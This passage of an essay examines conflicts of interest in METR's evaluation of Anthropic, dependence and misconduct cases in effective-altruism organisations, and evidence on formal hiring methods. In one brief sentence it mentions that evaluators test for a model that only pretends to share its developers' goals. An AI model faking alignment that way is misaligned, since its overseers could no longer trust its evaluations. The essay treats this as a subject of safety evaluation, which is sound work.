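Tallinn's case is more direct. METR lists recommendations by Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funding sources. If Tallinn still owns Anthropic shares, a METR report that damaged Anthropic would cost one of METR's donors money. METR's many other donors reduce this pressure but don't eliminate it.

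Donations from Anthropic's staff are a newer problem. METR can decline a donation from an employee, but the same employee might give to a pooled fund whose managers then choose to support METR. METR will need a rule for how much of a fund's money can come from AI companies' employees before it refuses a grant from that fund.

### Access that Anthropic can withdraw

METR cannot do this kind of work unless Anthropic gives it access. SE Gyges stresses that Anthropic can dismiss METR, unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its government supervisor. The White House accord that Anthropic signed in September 2026 commits it to working with outside auditors or evaluators, but Anthropic could meet that commitment without METR. An evaluator might soften a finding to protect its access, perhaps telling itself that it will do more good by staying.

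For METR's largest assessment so far, its staff worked inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined time at that of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. By October, six METR employees had desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

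METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and AP (2026) attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group". But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted information.

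Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR's central estimate was that scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, but other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Someone who mildly wanted to please Anthropic could choose a convenient figure in that range without being dishonest. But it isn't obvious which figure would be convenient. METR published two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and news of faster progress might attract investors while alarming regulators.

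METR has some defences against quiet editing. For its 2025 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, METR saw drafts with and without the redactions. In a March 2026 review, METR (2026) assessed whether Anthropic's stated reasons for its redactions were good and whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest in transparency. These checks guard against misleading omissions as long as readers trust METR.

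### Friends, former colleagues and future employers

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also disclosed that it worked from Constellation, the Berkeley research centre, alongside some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges quotes this admission with approval, then points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a firm would normally have to step aside from auditing it.

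That is a reasonable standard, but SE Gyges's most vivid examples don't show that METR falls short of it. The marriage and the shared house connect Anthropic's founders to Karnofsky, a former funder who doesn't work at METR. Still, readers can't tell from METR's general statement whether anyone with a close friend at Anthropic worked on a particular report. A statement for each report, even without names, would be more useful.

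The prospect of a future job may influence evaluators more than old friendships do. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, has published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Evaluators using its checklist must state whether anyone on the team also works for the company being evaluated or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found that one evaluator on METR's Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but it could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

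The checklist also misses people who have recently left a company. Tom Cunningham joined METR from OpenAI and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* requires authors to report competing interests from the previous 48 months. Readers need to know about a former job because it may make someone too kind to old colleagues or too hard on them.

An evaluator can also have a tie to a rival of the company it evaluates. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would assess OpenAI from inside. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't forbid the arrangement.

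*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a wider structure in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tells staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman suggests imagining oil companies in Anthropic's place, with a charity funded by their investors paying for a group called "Cleaner Futures".

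Most people would distrust that group, and they would be right to want more information. But the comparison leaves out the donors' motives. Many of these donors paid for evaluators because they feared what AI companies would build, which is not why tobacco companies sponsor research on smoking. Still, a donor who started with good motives may not welcome bad news about an investment later. Bak-Coleman's argument is therefore a good case for disclosure, but weaker evidence that any particular assessment is wrong.

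### When evaluators and companies think alike

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in AI Frontiers, that effective altruists are now too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. Part of this criticism concerns ideas, which can bias even an evaluator who has no shares, friends or job prospects at the company.

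METR helped develop the approach behind policies like the one Karnofsky works on, in which a company strengthens its safeguards as tests show its models becoming more capable. METR staff may check carefully whether Anthropic has crossed one of its thresholds, but be slower to doubt that thresholds are a sensible way to manage the risk. Someone who thinks Anthropic shouldn't build such models at all would be more likely to question the approach itself.

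Evaluators who share Anthropic's outlook aren't guilty of misconduct, just as hospital inspectors aren't for believing in medicine. Recusal can't help, because a replacement may well share the same outlook. Anthropic could choose some evaluators who disagree with its approach and let them set their own questions. It already works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and it was in early discussions with Hugging Face in October, so its evaluators' backgrounds may become more varied.

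### What would show bias?

All these ties create opportunities for bias, but to show actual bias, a critic would need evidence that METR treats Anthropic more gently than the facts justify.

METR's published reviews, however, suggest that it is independent of Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, the way it framed the questions and their lack of detail. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

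These findings are real but limited evidence of independence. Suppose an impartial evaluator would publish serious criticism in 60% of its reviews, and one that wanted to please the company would do so in 30%, to stay credible. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely should put the chance of favouritism at 33% after one critical review and 20% after two. The real reduction after two reviews is probably smaller, because some of the same people may have worked on both.

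Defenders of these arrangements also argue that hardly anyone without ties is qualified. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, including when a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. People learn this mainly at AI companies, at safety nonprofits and on fellowships. But METR's objections to the survey were partly about ordinary research methods, and a statistician with no ties to AI safety could have raised several of them. The shortage of experts justifies having some people with ties on a team, but it doesn't explain why everyone on the team should have them.

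Researchers could test for favouritism directly by giving METR staff and qualified outsiders the same evidence, with the company's name removed where possible. If METR's staff rated Anthropic's risks lower than the outsiders did, but rated other companies' risks about the same, favouritism would be a likely explanation. Researchers could also check whether evaluators who later joined Anthropic had been more lenient than their colleagues. METR would have to publicly list every review it began, because a company could otherwise benefit from reviews that ended without public notice.

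### Which safeguard fits which tie?

| Tie | Most useful safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A donor owns Anthropic shares | Disclosure of large stakes, early sale, and a limit on any one donor's share of the budget | Hope of further gifts |
| The evaluator receives tokens | Publish their value and pay for those not needed for testing | Reliance on the company for the tests |
| The company can end access | A fixed contract, or a legal right of access | Disputes over redactions |
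| A team member seeks or recently left a job there | Removal during talks, and a cooling-off period | Friendships with former colleagues |
| A team member has a partner or close friend there | Recusal, and disclosure for each report | Colleagues' loyalty to one another |
| Evaluator and company share an outlook | Evaluators with different views, and published evidence | Secrets that only a few people can check |

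Anthropic's stock market listing adds one form of public disclosure. US rules require a listed company to report transactions above $120,000 in which its directors, executives, largest shareholders or their immediate families have a material interest. The rule would normally cover an executive's spouse who earns more than that, but it would not cover a housemate, a close friend or a former colleague at a funder.

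A one-year ban on joining Anthropic after evaluating it would remove much of the temptation for evaluators to favor the company in the hope of a job there. It would also make METR, which told reporters it had about 35 employees, less attractive to people who can earn far more at AI companies, and a longer ban would deter more of them. METR could apply this cooling-off period only to staff who write or approve a report's conclusions, and pay them for the restriction, as some investment firms do when a trader leaves.

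## What happens when an employer or funder is also a friend, landlord or partner?

If someone's employer is also their landlord, main referee and close friend, they can lose their job, home, reference and friendship by making a single complaint. They may put up with things they would otherwise refuse, even if nobody threatens them. Most of the public cases come from effective altruism generally rather than from AI safety organizations, and nobody knows whether misconduct is more common there than elsewhere. Employers could remove much of the danger cheaply, mainly by not housing their staff and by sending complaints to someone outside their social circle.

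### How one complaint can cost everything

Suppose two people each have $6,000 in savings, spend $2,000 a month, and lose their jobs after complaining about their managers. The first rents from a stranger and has a good reference from an earlier job, so they find new work in two months and have $2,000 left. The second lived in their manager's house and has only worked for the manager and the manager's friends. They spend $2,000 on the deposit for a new room, and because they lack a good reference, their job search takes four months. Their money runs out after two.

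An employee whose manager is also a friend, landlord or partner has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the manager may never realize it. A grantmaker can have the same hold over a researcher who is also a housemate and lives on a one-year stipend.

Dependence on an employer who is also a friend, landlord or partner harms people who have been hired, rather than the strangers who mainly lose out from favouritism in hiring. Even a perfectly fair selection process therefore doesn't prevent it. Recusal doesn't help much either, because it covers one decision and the relationship continues afterwards.

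### TIME's investigation

On 3 February 2023, TIME reported that seven women connected to effective altruism had described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people and corroborated the women's accounts through documents, other people involved, and people the women had told soon afterwards. Many of the women asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals from the few people and organizations that controlled desirable jobs.

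Only some of the accounts involved AI. Sonia Joseph was 22 and starting a career in AI research when she met a prominent man in the field who was nearly twice her age. She told TIME that he defended sexual relationships between older men and very young women, and that she felt he was grooming her. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan said men at informal gatherings had pressed her to join polyamorous relationships, but TIME reports no link between those approaches and AI safety jobs. An EA Forum post, *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, quotes a separate article in which a woman accused an AI researcher she had dated of sexual misconduct. Both articles leave many people unnamed, so they may describe some of the same cases.

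TIME also described a San Francisco house, run by a man and a woman, whose residents included AI researchers and effective altruists. When the man's former girlfriend accused him of sexual misconduct, his co-leader recommended that he step down, and both women said the other residents then turned on her. The man denied the allegations and said his co-leader was using them to take control of the house. He eventually resigned as co-leader.

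The residents discussed the accusation in a shared document. One of them reasoned that if 1% to 10% of people have committed sexual assault, there was a 27% to 96% chance of living with someone who had. That arithmetic is right for a house of about 31 people, but the residents had a specific allegation about one man, and the general rate of assault is little help in judging whether it was true.

They brought in a mediator who was known in the community for this work. The woman who co-led the house recalled the mediator advising them never to go to the police. The mediator told TIME that her words had been misrepresented, and that she often advises against involving the police because it can retraumatize people. In a different dispute, the mediator advised both sides while dating the accused man, so the woman making the complaint didn't have a neutral person to take it to. The mediator didn't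 consider that an official mediation.

Julia Wise, who handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), told TIME she had received about 20 a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She questioned whether the movement was responsible, since some of the accused had barely been involved in it. That is a reasonable point about blame, but the number of complaints can't show how common misconduct is, because nobody knows how many people are in the community or how much misconduct goes unreported. One contributor to *EA sexual harassment*, a discussion of whether the movement is worse than other places, argued that the answer matters because only a worse-than-average record would justify extra suspicion, but an employer needs a working complaints process whatever the answer is.

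### A complaint about a friend on the board

One woman told TIME that an influential figure arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, and that she was surprised to find she was expected to stay at his home. She said he told her he had needed to masturbate before seeing her.

Later that month the board of Effective Ventures UK (Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues) identified him as Owen Cotton-Barratt, a fellow board member, and announced that he had resigned on 11 February. Effective Ventures was then the umbrella organization for CEA. The incident had happened more than five years earlier. Cotton-Barratt's account differed from TIME's in scope and emphasis, but he accepted that he had made significant mistakes. He said he had suggested the woman as a candidate but had no role at the organization interviewing her. He had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied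 AI among other risks, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether the job was in AI safety.

The woman had reported the incident to Wise in 2021. Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt's, and he sat on the board of the charity that employed Wise. Wise told the woman about the friendship, and they went ahead because neither could think of a better option. Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt and some of his colleagues, Cotton-Barratt apologized, and the woman said she was relieved. But Wise didn't tell the full board until after TIME's article, and has since apologized for not getting more help.

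After an outside law firm investigated, the boards of Effective Ventures (EV) reported in early 2024 that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was. Some of the women found him hard to avoid, including one who was staying at his house. The boards said that in at least one case he kept making unwanted contact after being asked to stop. He said this finding confused him, but he accepted that the overall impression was broadly accurate and said he deeply regretted his actions.

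The boards banned him from EV's activities for two years, until 11 February 2025, and required training on sexual misconduct before he could return. They would also review any grant application he made to EV during the ban. They found no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise, but criticized the lack of any formal way to hand the case to someone else. They withheld some of their evidence to protect the women's anonymity, so outsiders can't fully check these findings.

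Cotton-Barratt has written that he was hardly aware of his power over the woman in TIME's article, while she was very aware of it. He concluded that he couldn't reasonably have expected her to tell him if she was uncomfortable. Probably the most useful lesson of the case is that a senior person who asks a junior one whether everything is fine may get a polite yes and believe it.

### The dispute over Nonlinear

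Nonlinear is a small organization that supports AI safety projects. Its three leaders, a couple and the man's brother, travelled the world together. In 2022 two employees, known in public accounts as Alice and Chloe, lived and travelled with them. Much of the employees' work was operations and household tasks rather than AI research.

In *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023), Ben Pace reported that two women had had terrible experiences with Nonlinear and feared retaliation. Pace, who had managed a shared office for people in the field, spent 100 to 200 hours on the investigation and paid each woman $5,000 after publishing. He warned readers that he had mostly searched for negative information. Nonlinear replied three months later with contracts, screenshots and an appendix of about 200 pages.

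| Subject | What the employees told Pace | Nonlinear's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 a month plus living costs, with unclear limits on what those covered | A package worth about $70,000 a year; Alice later chose her own cash pay, equal to $72,000 a year |
| Housing | The leaders refused requests to live separately | Alice lived apart from them for two of her four months |
| Outside contact | The leaders discouraged time with family, partners and local people | Staff could invite friends and family; Chloe's boyfriend lived with them for two of her five months |
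| Driving | The leaders strongly encouraged Chloe to run errands by car without a licence | Chloe wanted to drive, and they had offered to pay for taxis |
| Project money | Alice expected control of a project's funds, then learned Nonlinear would hold them | The project belonged to Nonlinear, and Alice was its manager |

Some of these accounts are compatible. The leaders could have refused a request for separate housing in one place even if Alice lived apart from them in another. Nonlinear's evidence about Chloe's boyfriend counts against the claim that she was isolated, but Nonlinear also paid his rent and groceries, so this part of her life partly depended on her employer.

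The pay package shows the dependence most clearly. Even by Nonlinear's own figures, about $58,000 of the $70,000 was travel, rent, food and other costs, so an employee who quit would lose her home and more than four-fifths of the package on the same day. If Chloe saved her entire stipend, as Nonlinear believes she did, she would have had about $5,000 after five months.

The two sides also disagree about whether Nonlinear threatened Alice. Nonlinear itself says one of its leaders told her to stop spreading falsehoods or they would share their side, which would end her career. Nonlinear argues that anyone may correct a damaging lie and that it is kinder to give a warning first. That is fair if the stories were false, but a former employee with a true complaint would find the same message frightening, because the sender knew many of the people who might hire her next.

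Nonlinear had a stronger complaint about Pace's process. Pace spoke to its leaders for about three hours before publishing, but wouldn't wait a week for them to assemble their evidence. Nonlinear threatened to sue but later decided not to. It also said Pace had quoted "Good summary!" from its reply but left out the rest, where it said the draft contained dozens of false claims. Pace later said he would look further into the two or three points that most contradicted his article. No independent investigator seems to have examined both sides' evidence, so outsiders can't settle most of the factual disputes.

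Nonlinear called the accusations almost entirely false or misleading, but it stopped living with employees and dropped the pay structure. Both changes seem wise regardless of who was right. Nonlinear had advertised Chloe's job and says she beat 75 other applicants, so more open recruitment wouldn't have prevented the dispute.

### New rules, and a case that tested them

EV's boards told CEA's community health team, which handles complaints from across the movement, to write policies on conflicts of interest and on when to alert others. Describing the new practice, Wise later said that in one difficult case two staff members had separately written down their questions and proposals before agreeing on a plan. Wise also said the team checked its cases every month and was developing a way to get independent opinions on complaints about anyone with power over the team.

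Local groups have rules too. EA DC's *Code of Conduct* bans romantic or sexual messages in the group's online spaces and at its events, including sharing dating profiles. EA UK's *Sexual Harassment Policy* commits the group to taking allegations seriously, whatever a person's position in the community and wherever the harassment happened. EA DC's ban is clearer than EA UK's commitment, but it doesn't cover a private dinner at someone's house. Wise advises grantmakers not to date people they have funded, which covers the most obvious danger in their case.

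A case at CEA, unrelated to AI safety, gives some evidence of how well the newer arrangements work. *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, which a former employee published under the name Frances in February 2026, describes a document that a colleague wrote in November 2024. The document contained an account of a rape Frances had suffered outside work and speculation about her mental health. Several senior managers, including the chief executive, received it, and none of them acted on that content for about nine months. Frances knew about the document only because one of the recipients told her.

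As Frances understood it, the community health team tried to step in, but CEA treated it as a human resources matter. After she complained, outside lawyers concluded that the document was harassment. CEA proposed keeping the two apart through measures such as set walking routes and meal times, and she resigned. She then appealed to the board, whose investigator found that the document was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The colleague left, and CEA hired an experienced HR manager and adopted a new policy on professional and personal interactions.

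In the comments on *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, apologized and accepted that CEA had made serious mistakes. He said staff had focused on the workplace complaints in the document and missed the harm in the rest of it. Frances has said the investigator found no evidence that managers knowingly ignored harassment.

CEA had already revised its anti-harassment policy after an earlier case and had a specialist team nearby, but neither helped while the people responsible for acting were the ones who had read the document and done nothing. The outcome changed after someone outside that group investigated, although by then Frances had also told the board she would publish her account. This is a single case, so it can't show how often the process fails.

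### What employers could separate

Close communities have benefits. The San Francisco house gave people an affordable place to live in an expensive city. Friends can also protect each other. One commenter on EV's findings said Cotton-Barratt's advice had helped her through a manipulative situation involving other people. Adults are free to choose unusual homes and relationships, and TIME noted that many women in the movement happily choose polyamory. Pace also thought consenting adults are free to take jobs that end up hurting them.

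I think this is a good argument against banning friendships or shared houses, but it doesn't justify combining them with power over someone's job.

 

An employer can stay friends with its staff and still pay them in cash rather than in housing, so that they can rent from someone else. If it must provide housing, it can promise in writing that anyone who quits may stay for two months. It can put job candidates up in a hotel. When a manager and an employee start a relationship, someone else can take over decisions about the employee's pay, reviews and references.

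Separate reporting lines work only if the people on them are independent of each other. At Nonlinear, an employee who took a complaint about one leader to another would have been talking to that leader's partner or brother. Very small organizations need an outside investigator, whom they could share. If 20 of them each paid $2,000 a year, they would have $40,000 for an investigator whom no single organization could dismiss. An outside investigator also protects people who are falsely accused, since a finding in their favour is more believable when it doesn't come from a friend.

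Funders could require some of this. According to Pace, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Nonlinear $599,000 in 2022. A funder making a grant that large could easily insist on written contracts and regular salaries. Staff would also need a way to contact the funder directly.

Confidentiality is harder to get right. Wise preferred to restrict people's activities as privately as possible, to avoid ruining someone over an unfounded complaint. But she learned of four situations involving Cotton-Barratt from different people at different times, and says she should have taken the pattern more seriously. A confidential record that at least two caseworkers review would make such patterns easier to notice without publishing anyone's name.

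People who have a salary, a lease in their own name and a referee outside the circle risk less by complaining, but these protections can't stop friends from taking sides. One woman told TIME that after she made an accusation, friends cut her off in similarly worded messages.

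## Has formal recruitment replaced referrals, and does it choose better?

AI safety employers now use formal recruitment alongside referrals, but it hasn't replaced them. Some get hundreds of applications for an advertised job and test candidates in several stages, yet contacts still affect who applies and what scores well on the tests. Work tests and structured interviews predict job performance better than informal conversations do, though only moderately well. Nobody seems to have compared people hired by AI safety organizations through open rounds with those hired through referrals.

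### From advertisement to offer

In a formal process, the employer first writes down what the job requires and how it will judge candidates, then advertises widely. Applicants fill in a short form, and the plausible ones do a work test, a task of a few hours that resembles the job. Someone removes the names before grading, and everyone who reaches a preset score goes on to a structured interview. Interviewers ask all candidates the same questions and score the answers on the same scale. One or two finalists may do a paid work trial lasting days or weeks. The employer phones referees last, so that praise from a famous researcher can't influence how graders score the work test.

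In *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team*, Open Philanthropy's recruiting manager, Anya Hunt, wrote that candidates usually did a paid work test before any interview because impressive résumés had done "a surprisingly bad job of predicting work test performance". She had also stopped asking for most cover letters because their formatting made them hard to anonymize. The process was unusually long, and Open Philanthropy sometimes lost candidates to other offers, but Hunt thought this was generally better than hiring someone on too little information.

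The résumé finding shows that résumés and the tests measure different things, but it doesn't show which better predicts job performance.

### Open Philanthropy's 2018 round

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy advertised for "generalist" research analysts, meaning researchers who could work on many subjects. It publicized the jobs through a podcast, social media, university departments and personal messages. Candidates went through a résumé screen, three remote work tests, an interview and a three-month trial in person. Staff graded the work tests without seeing names, and candidates were paid for their time.

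Muehlhauser, in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, gave figures for the later stages but no total number of applicants:

| Stage | People | Came through several sources in existing networks | Might not have applied without encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results on the work tests | 58 | 90% | 26% |
| Invited to the trial | 17 | at least 10 | 7 |
| Hired | 5 | at least 2 | 3 |

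None of the 58 came from messages to people with no prior connection to Open Philanthropy. This is not strong evidence that networks supply the best candidates, because Muehlhauser did not give the share of all applicants who came through networks. If that share was also 90%, people from the network did no better than anyone else. He did report that about 40% of all applicants would have needed a US visa, compared with 30% of the 58.

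The tests may also have favoured insiders. One simulated a grant evaluation, and Muehlhauser thought it "may have unduly rewarded past familiarity with particular ideas". Removing names doesn't fix this, because the grader can still see whether an answer uses the expected concepts. Tests borrowed from GiveWell, which had refined them over several years, seemed fairer and more reliable but were less relevant to the job.

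Twelve people took part in the trial, and Open Philanthropy hired four of them. It hired a fifth person without a trial because of their outstanding test results. Trialists who got no offer were entitled to three months' severance. Open Philanthropy may therefore have paid up to 60 months' salary to make four hires (12 three-month trials and up to eight severance payments).

In most cases staff couldn't tell who suited the job until about two months into the trial, partly because much of the work was new and they had no finished examples to compare with. The delay counts in favour of referrals from colleagues who have worked with a candidate for much longer than two months. Trialists also found the programme more stressful than the organizers had expected.

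Open Philanthropy didn't repeat the experiment on the same scale. It was hiring more analysts by early 2019, but Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that this round "has not been publicly advertised". The round may have drawn on strong candidates from the year before, which would have been a sensible use of the earlier work, but anyone who had become interested since then would have missed it.

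Unsuccessful applicants also lost time. The pseudonymous *After one year of applying for EA jobs* describes 20 applications for positions in effective altruism, which took the equivalent of seven to eight weeks of full-time work and led to no offers. Only four of the 20 processes paid the applicant anything. Open Philanthropy's round alone took 22 hours. A commenter who got further in that round estimated 18 to 22 hours and received $1,100, which was more per hour than the commenter earned as a freelance writer.

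### How well tests and interviews predict performance

Psychologists usually judge a hiring method by correlating candidates' scores with how well supervisors later rate their work. The correlation is 0 if the scores don't predict the ratings at all and 1 if they predict them perfectly. Until 2022, the standard estimates came from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. That year, *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, re-examined decades of these studies and concluded that most methods work less well than people had thought.

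| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in about nine settings out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample (work test) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Much of the fall comes from a statistical correction. If a company hires only the tenth of applicants with the highest test scores, its employees' scores will be so similar that they seem to predict little about their work. Researchers then have to adjust the correlation upwards to estimate how well the test would sort all applicants. But Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) that about 80% of the studies tested existing employees,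 whom the company had usually hired on other grounds. Those employees' scores varied nearly as much as applicants' scores would have, so the usual adjustment was far too large.

Other psychologists reject the new ranking. In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) call the ranking "flawed and misleading" because it corrects the figures for some methods and not others, so a difference between two methods may come from the correction rather than the methods themselves. They also object to ranking interviews against abilities such as intelligence, which an interview may partly measure. *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, by Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), argues for keeping cognitive tests in hiring and admissions.

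This dispute matters less for the choice between structured and unstructured interviews, because structured interviews come out well ahead in both the 1998 and the 2022 estimates. An AI safety organization could switch to them at almost no cost by agreeing on the questions and scoring in advance.

In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues recommend using the averages as a guide to choosing methods, not as a prediction for a particular employer. They also accept that supervisors' ratings may be a poor measure of performance. This is a serious limitation for safety research, where a supervisor may underrate someone who keeps finding problems with the team's favourite idea.

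An employer that relies mainly on work tests could also lose some of the diversity it gained by advertising openly. In the research that Sackett and colleagues summarize, white candidates outscored Black candidates by an average of 0.67 standard deviations on work samples, but only 0.23 in structured interviews. Work samples also suit people who can already do the job, so they are less useful for choosing beginners to train.

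The new ranking doesn't include reference checks. According to *Reference Checking*, guidance from the US government's personnel office (OPM), they predict performance better than years of education or experience but less well than cognitive tests. They also improve predictions when combined with other methods. They work better when the employer asks every referee the same questions, usually by phone. This structure may also make references fairer, since letters about women more often contain hedging and faint praise, a bias that doesn't appear in structured questionnaires.

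These general findings may not apply to the trusted colleagues whose references AI safety employers value most. But in the MATS data, having a referee at a safety organization did not help predict how fellows would do once reviewers' scores were taken into account.

### Choosing one person from 100

Suppose 100 people apply for a job, their future performance would follow a bell curve, and the employer hires the one with the highest score. The table shows how that person is likely to perform compared with the other applicants:

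| Correlation between score and performance | Hire's average performance | Chance the hire is below average | Chance the hire is in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a random choice) | average | 50% | 10% |
| 0.19 (unstructured interview) | 0.5 standard deviations above average | 31% | 21% |
| 0.33 (work sample) | 0.8 above | 19% | 32% |
| 0.40 (job knowledge test) | 1.0 above | 14% | 38% |

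A correlation of 0.4 is very useful. The typical hire would do better than about 84 of the 100 applicants, and the risk of choosing someone below average would fall from one in two to about one in seven. Combining methods raises the correlation. Sackett and colleagues found an average of 0.47 across all combinations of five common methods.

But even at 0.4, the top scorer has only about a 7% chance of being the best person in the pool. An employer that leaves a job open for months to find the best candidate will rarely identify that person. It would usually lose little by hiring the second- or third-highest scorer if that person could start sooner.

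### Open rounds in 2026

For their follow-up study, Linnik and Ismaili interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into AI safety, along with seven organization leaders and people who help employers find staff. The career changers had an average of about 15 years' experience in fields such as law, government, healthcare and technology. Most of them were interviewed after responding to the pair's earlier article on hiring, so frustrated applicants may be over-represented. The findings don't separate people who had found work from those still looking.

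One interviewee reported a speed of 30 seconds per CV. At that rate, reading the 670 applications for one special projects job would take under six hours, compared with about 56 hours at five minutes each. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed qualified to advance, yet some positions stayed empty for months.

Employers also had trouble trusting résumés. Some applicants had tailored theirs so closely to the job that they couldn't discuss the listed experience on a call. At one organization, candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did poorly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled by setting priorities and using independent judgement. That is a good argument for testing applicants before rejecting them based on their résumés.

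One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. The candidate would have expected fewer stages for a more senior job in another industry. Another candidate spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know what they had submitted, so that work couldn't inform the interviewer's judgement.

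Linnik and Ismaili estimate that if 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, they spend 2,000 hours in total, only four of them by the person hired. Even if 90% of the applications were low-effort AI text, the other 50 would take 200 hours. The arithmetic is right, but calling the unsuccessful applicants' hours wasted goes a little too far, because the employer needs some of those applications to compare candidates and some applicants learn from a good test.

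The total also depends heavily on how many people reach the long stages. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's recruitment data for 2021 and 2022, its main vacancies attracted an average of 54 applications, and about 26 people reached the first assessment. From that stage on, they spent an estimated 1.9 hours each, or roughly 50 hours per vacancy, not counting the initial form. For one product manager job, 52 people applied, 28 had a screening interview, 20 did a trial task, seven had a longer interview, two did a work trial and one got the job.

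### How networks survive inside formal hiring

Before an open hiring round begins, someone has to persuade good people to apply. Personal encouragement seems to have mattered for three of Open Philanthropy's five hires in 2018, and employers are most likely to encourage people they or their friends have met. An equally able outsider may assume the advertisement is meant for someone else.

Familiarity with the community can count as a qualification. Five people on the hiring side told Linnik and Ismaili that some questions meant to test candidates' values actually tested whether they had attended the right events, joined the right programmes or learned the right vocabulary. Nine career changers didn't know which signals mattered. One tried describing the same experience differently depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about mission alignment or competence. In a comment on the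 study, a public health worker with over 20 years' experience said that several people had described former government employees as too rigid for AI safety.

Employers reasonably want to know whether candidates care about the work. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers wanted people who could explain in their own words why AI risk mattered to them. In a structured interview, interviewers could ask every candidate for that explanation and score the quality of the reasoning, without giving credit for knowing which conferences to mention.

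The Centre for Effective Altruism also let some applicants skip stages but didn't report why. They may have had strong records, previous test results or a friend on the staff. If most fast-tracked candidates were referrals, an open round would be less open than it appeared. Employers could easily publish how many candidates they fast-track and why.

Organizations also pass candidates to one another. A commenter on *After one year of applying for EA jobs* said that Open Philanthropy had reused their tests from an earlier GiveWell application, then recommended them to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which passed their name on to MIRI. The commenter had agreed to the first recommendation and thought the system worked well. It saved repeated tests and helped someone whose application had led to no job, but it also meant that doing well in one formal process produced informal referrals to other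 employers.

Some employers still ask their contacts for referrals. In a discussion of Marais (2026) in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Ben West, who was hoping to hire generalists, considered how to attract highly skilled ones. West thought that putting "senior" in the job title might deter talented young people, and that describing the ability required might only test applicants' self-confidence. Asking trusted people for referrals worked, West wrote, but it "means I don't hire from outside my circle".

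### Do fellowships open the field or move the gate?

Fellowships accept applications from anyone and let employers watch people work before hiring them. A mentor's recommendation can then help someone without contacts in the field, much as a friend's referral helps an insider. The MATS figures support this to some extent. Roughly three-quarters of the people whom mentors' teams ranked for summer 2026 had no recorded referee at an AI safety organization, and many of them probably lacked the contacts to get a job directly.

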